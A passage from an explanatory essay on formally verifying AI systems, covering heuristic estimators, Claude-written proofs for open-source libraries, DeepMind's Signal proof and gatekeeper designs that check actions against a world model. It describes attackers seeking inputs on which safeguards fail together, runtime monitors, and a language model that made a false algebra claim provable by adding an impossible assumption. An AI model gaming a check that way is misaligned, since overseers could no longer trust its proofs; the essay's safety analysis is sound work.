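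Jiang and colleagues find the programs by making random changes and mostly keeping those that fit a set of examples better. They don't extract the programs from trained transformers, because the known translations work only for an idealised kind of transformer. A proof about a C-RASP program therefore applies to GPT-2 only if somebody also proves that the two behave alike, which is at least as hard as the original problem. C-RASP also can't express some simple rules, such as requiring a text to contain an even number of a's. These programs could replace a language model in a few narrow jobs, such as checking the format of an answer, but ordinary code would usually work just as well there.

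### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, takes a different approach to the noise problem. In the example with 1,000 unexplained terms, a proof has to allow for a sum of 10. If the terms are independent, however, the chance of a sum below −1 is less than one in ten million. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed in 2022 to formalize this kind of reasoning with a heuristic estimator, which would treat quantities as independent until someone supplies an argument that they are related, and then revise its estimate.

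Suppose two safeguards each fail on one prompt in 1,000. The default estimate, which treats the failures as independent, is that both fail on one prompt in a million. If we then learn that both fail on every prompt in a certain rare language, and that language accounts for one prompt in 2,000, the estimate rises to at least one in 2,000, or 500 times the default.

The argument for estimates is that a network may be safe for reasons that don't amount to a proof, just as mathematicians can have good grounds to believe a conjecture before anyone proves it. In that case, a proof of reasonable length may not exist. An estimate might also account for risks too rare to find by sampling.

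But an estimate is not a certificate, because it can be badly wrong without any warning if nobody notices a correlation. The independence assumption may hold for ordinary prompts and fail for an attacker's, since an attacker looks for inputs on which the errors reinforce each other. The method also has little experimental support so far. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, working on the centre's research programme, tried to estimate the probability of very rare outputs from small transformers. Methods that modelled the network's internal numbers did better than plain sampling, but a sampling method that steers towards the rare outputs did better still. Heuristic estimates would ease the precision problem by giving up soundness, and they need a specification as much as a proof does.

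### Proofs written by Claude

Outside neural networks, the amount of software that people can feasibly verify has grown greatly. Earlier, experts took years to verify seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, working with the company Theorem, had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Gross and Agrawal, lead authors on the compact-proofs paper, co-wrote the announcement.

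The specifications came from fuzz tests, which feed random data to a program and watch for crashes. Claude had to prove that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work covered 239 such tests and took a few weeks.

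OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report from a Russian software news site, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion lines. The lower total fits the per-program figure better, since 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would come to about 143 million.

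Nobody has to read AI-written proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant, because its small core program checks every step. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects it and the model has to try again, as in SAIL.

The guarantee covers the tested entry points, not every function in a library. It assumes a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a particular mathematical model of Linux. Most laptops and phones use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code. Claude found hundreds of bugs and wrote patches for them, so some of the proofs hold only for the repaired code. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the targets that Claude could not prove.

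Google DeepMind followed in November with work on the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports a Lean proof of about 6.5 million lines for the unmodified machine code of Signal's main library. The result depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. Those lines equal only 0.4% of the proof's size, but an error in them could make the whole result meaningless.

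Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, give an example of a formal statement that doesn't match its intended meaning. A language model had to formalise a deliberately wrong piece of algebra: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a provable theorem. They also cite a test in which the Lean compiler accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% matched the intended meaning.

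### Do trained weights have a short reason?

The number of possible inputs would not stop Claude from proving a language model safe, though that doesn't mean it could. Claude's proofs cover every possible file under 64 MB. The number of such files has more than 150 million digits, compared with 521 digits for the number of possible 100-token prompts.

Such proofs are possible because code usually works for a reason that a programmer built into it. Suppose a program reads a length n from a file and then copies n bytes into a 64-byte space. A careful programmer adds a check that stops the program if n is greater than 64. The proof that the copy always fits needs only that check, however large the file is. If the check is missing, the copy doesn't always fit, and Claude can add the check.

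Nobody wrote such a line into a language model. If the model refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal comes from billions of weights that training adjusted to lower a loss. There may be a short reason why those weights always lead to a refusal, but training can lower the loss without one. If the model sometimes fails to refuse, nobody knows how to insert the missing check without changing its other behaviour.

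The evidence from the largest-number transformers is mixed. Their main mechanism has a short description, which is enough to prove the models correct on 95% of inputs with 34 million operations. The remaining errors seem to have no short description, even though the models have only one layer and a very simple task. For large models, theory doesn't settle whether short proofs exist. An AI system can't find a short proof that doesn't exist, however good it is at mathematics, but nobody has shown that the statements people care about lack one.

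Certified training can be seen as a way to supply the missing reason. AI systems might speed up that research or invent better shapes and relaxations. Either use seems more promising than asking them for a proof about an existing model.

AI-written proofs already help with the code around a model, but they don't establish what the model will write. The program that rejects bank transfers above €100 is ordinary software, and a proof about its machine code removes most of the doubt about whether it will work as specified once deployed. Proofs can do the same for the program that runs the network. For example, a proof could establish the exact order in which that program adds numbers, and a certificate about the network could then take that order into account.

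### Checking the action instead of the model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, sets out a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. In one of several designs the framework allows, the AI system proposes an action and a separate gatekeeper lets it through only with a proof.

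Suppose an AI system controls a 100-litre water tank, and the specification is that the tank must not overflow. A sensor shows 60 litres and may be wrong by up to 2 litres. In the world model, water flows in at 6 to 7 litres per minute while the valve is open.

- The system proposes to open the valve for five minutes. The level can reach at most 62 + 35 = 97 litres, so the gatekeeper allows it.
- The system proposes six minutes. The level could reach 62 + 42 = 104 litres, so the gatekeeper refuses, although the tank would probably have stopped at about 99.

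The verifier again uses interval arithmetic, but applies it to the tank and doesn't analyse the inside of the AI system. The proof holds whether the system has 13,000 parameters or 2.8 trillion, and it still holds if the developer fine-tunes or quantises the system. The design therefore avoids the loose bounds of large networks and the most common reasons a certificate about a model becomes invalid.

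The difficulty is then in making the world model accurate. If rain can get into the tank and the world model leaves it out, the five-minute action may cause an overflow even though the proof is correct. Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that a proof is about symbols and its conclusion holds in the physical world only as far as the model does. He thinks no adequate model is in sight for the threats people fear most. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, a verifier would need a model of how the resulting molecule behaves in human bodies, as well as accurate measurements of the starting conditions. And a proof about a physical device may no longer apply if someone tampers with it, so inspectors would have to keep checking the device.

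Advocates reply that a useful world model can be incomplete as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, widening the inflow range beyond 6 to 7 litres per minute could allow for rain. The guarantee may also be probabilistic. Engineers already approve bridges and aircraft using approximate models with safety margins. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with sensor readings and switch to a simple backup controller if they disagree.

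These replies are convincing for a tank, and probably for a power grid or a factory, where engineers have good models and there are few possible actions. They are weaker for the cases that concern Dickson. A range wide enough to cover everything an unknown protein might do would make the gatekeeper reject almost every sequence. Dickson also doubted that AI would improve formal verification much before dangerous systems arrived. The software proofs of 2026 are evidence against that prediction, but they concern programs, whose behaviour follows from a written definition of the processor, and no such definition exists for biology.

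Chatbots are even harder, because the harm a text does depends on who reads it. If the world model included readers, a specification could refer to actual harm instead of forbidden words, but nobody has a model of readers that could support a proof. For now, the approach is better suited to AI agents that act through a narrow channel, such as a valve, a payment system or a database, than to open conversation.
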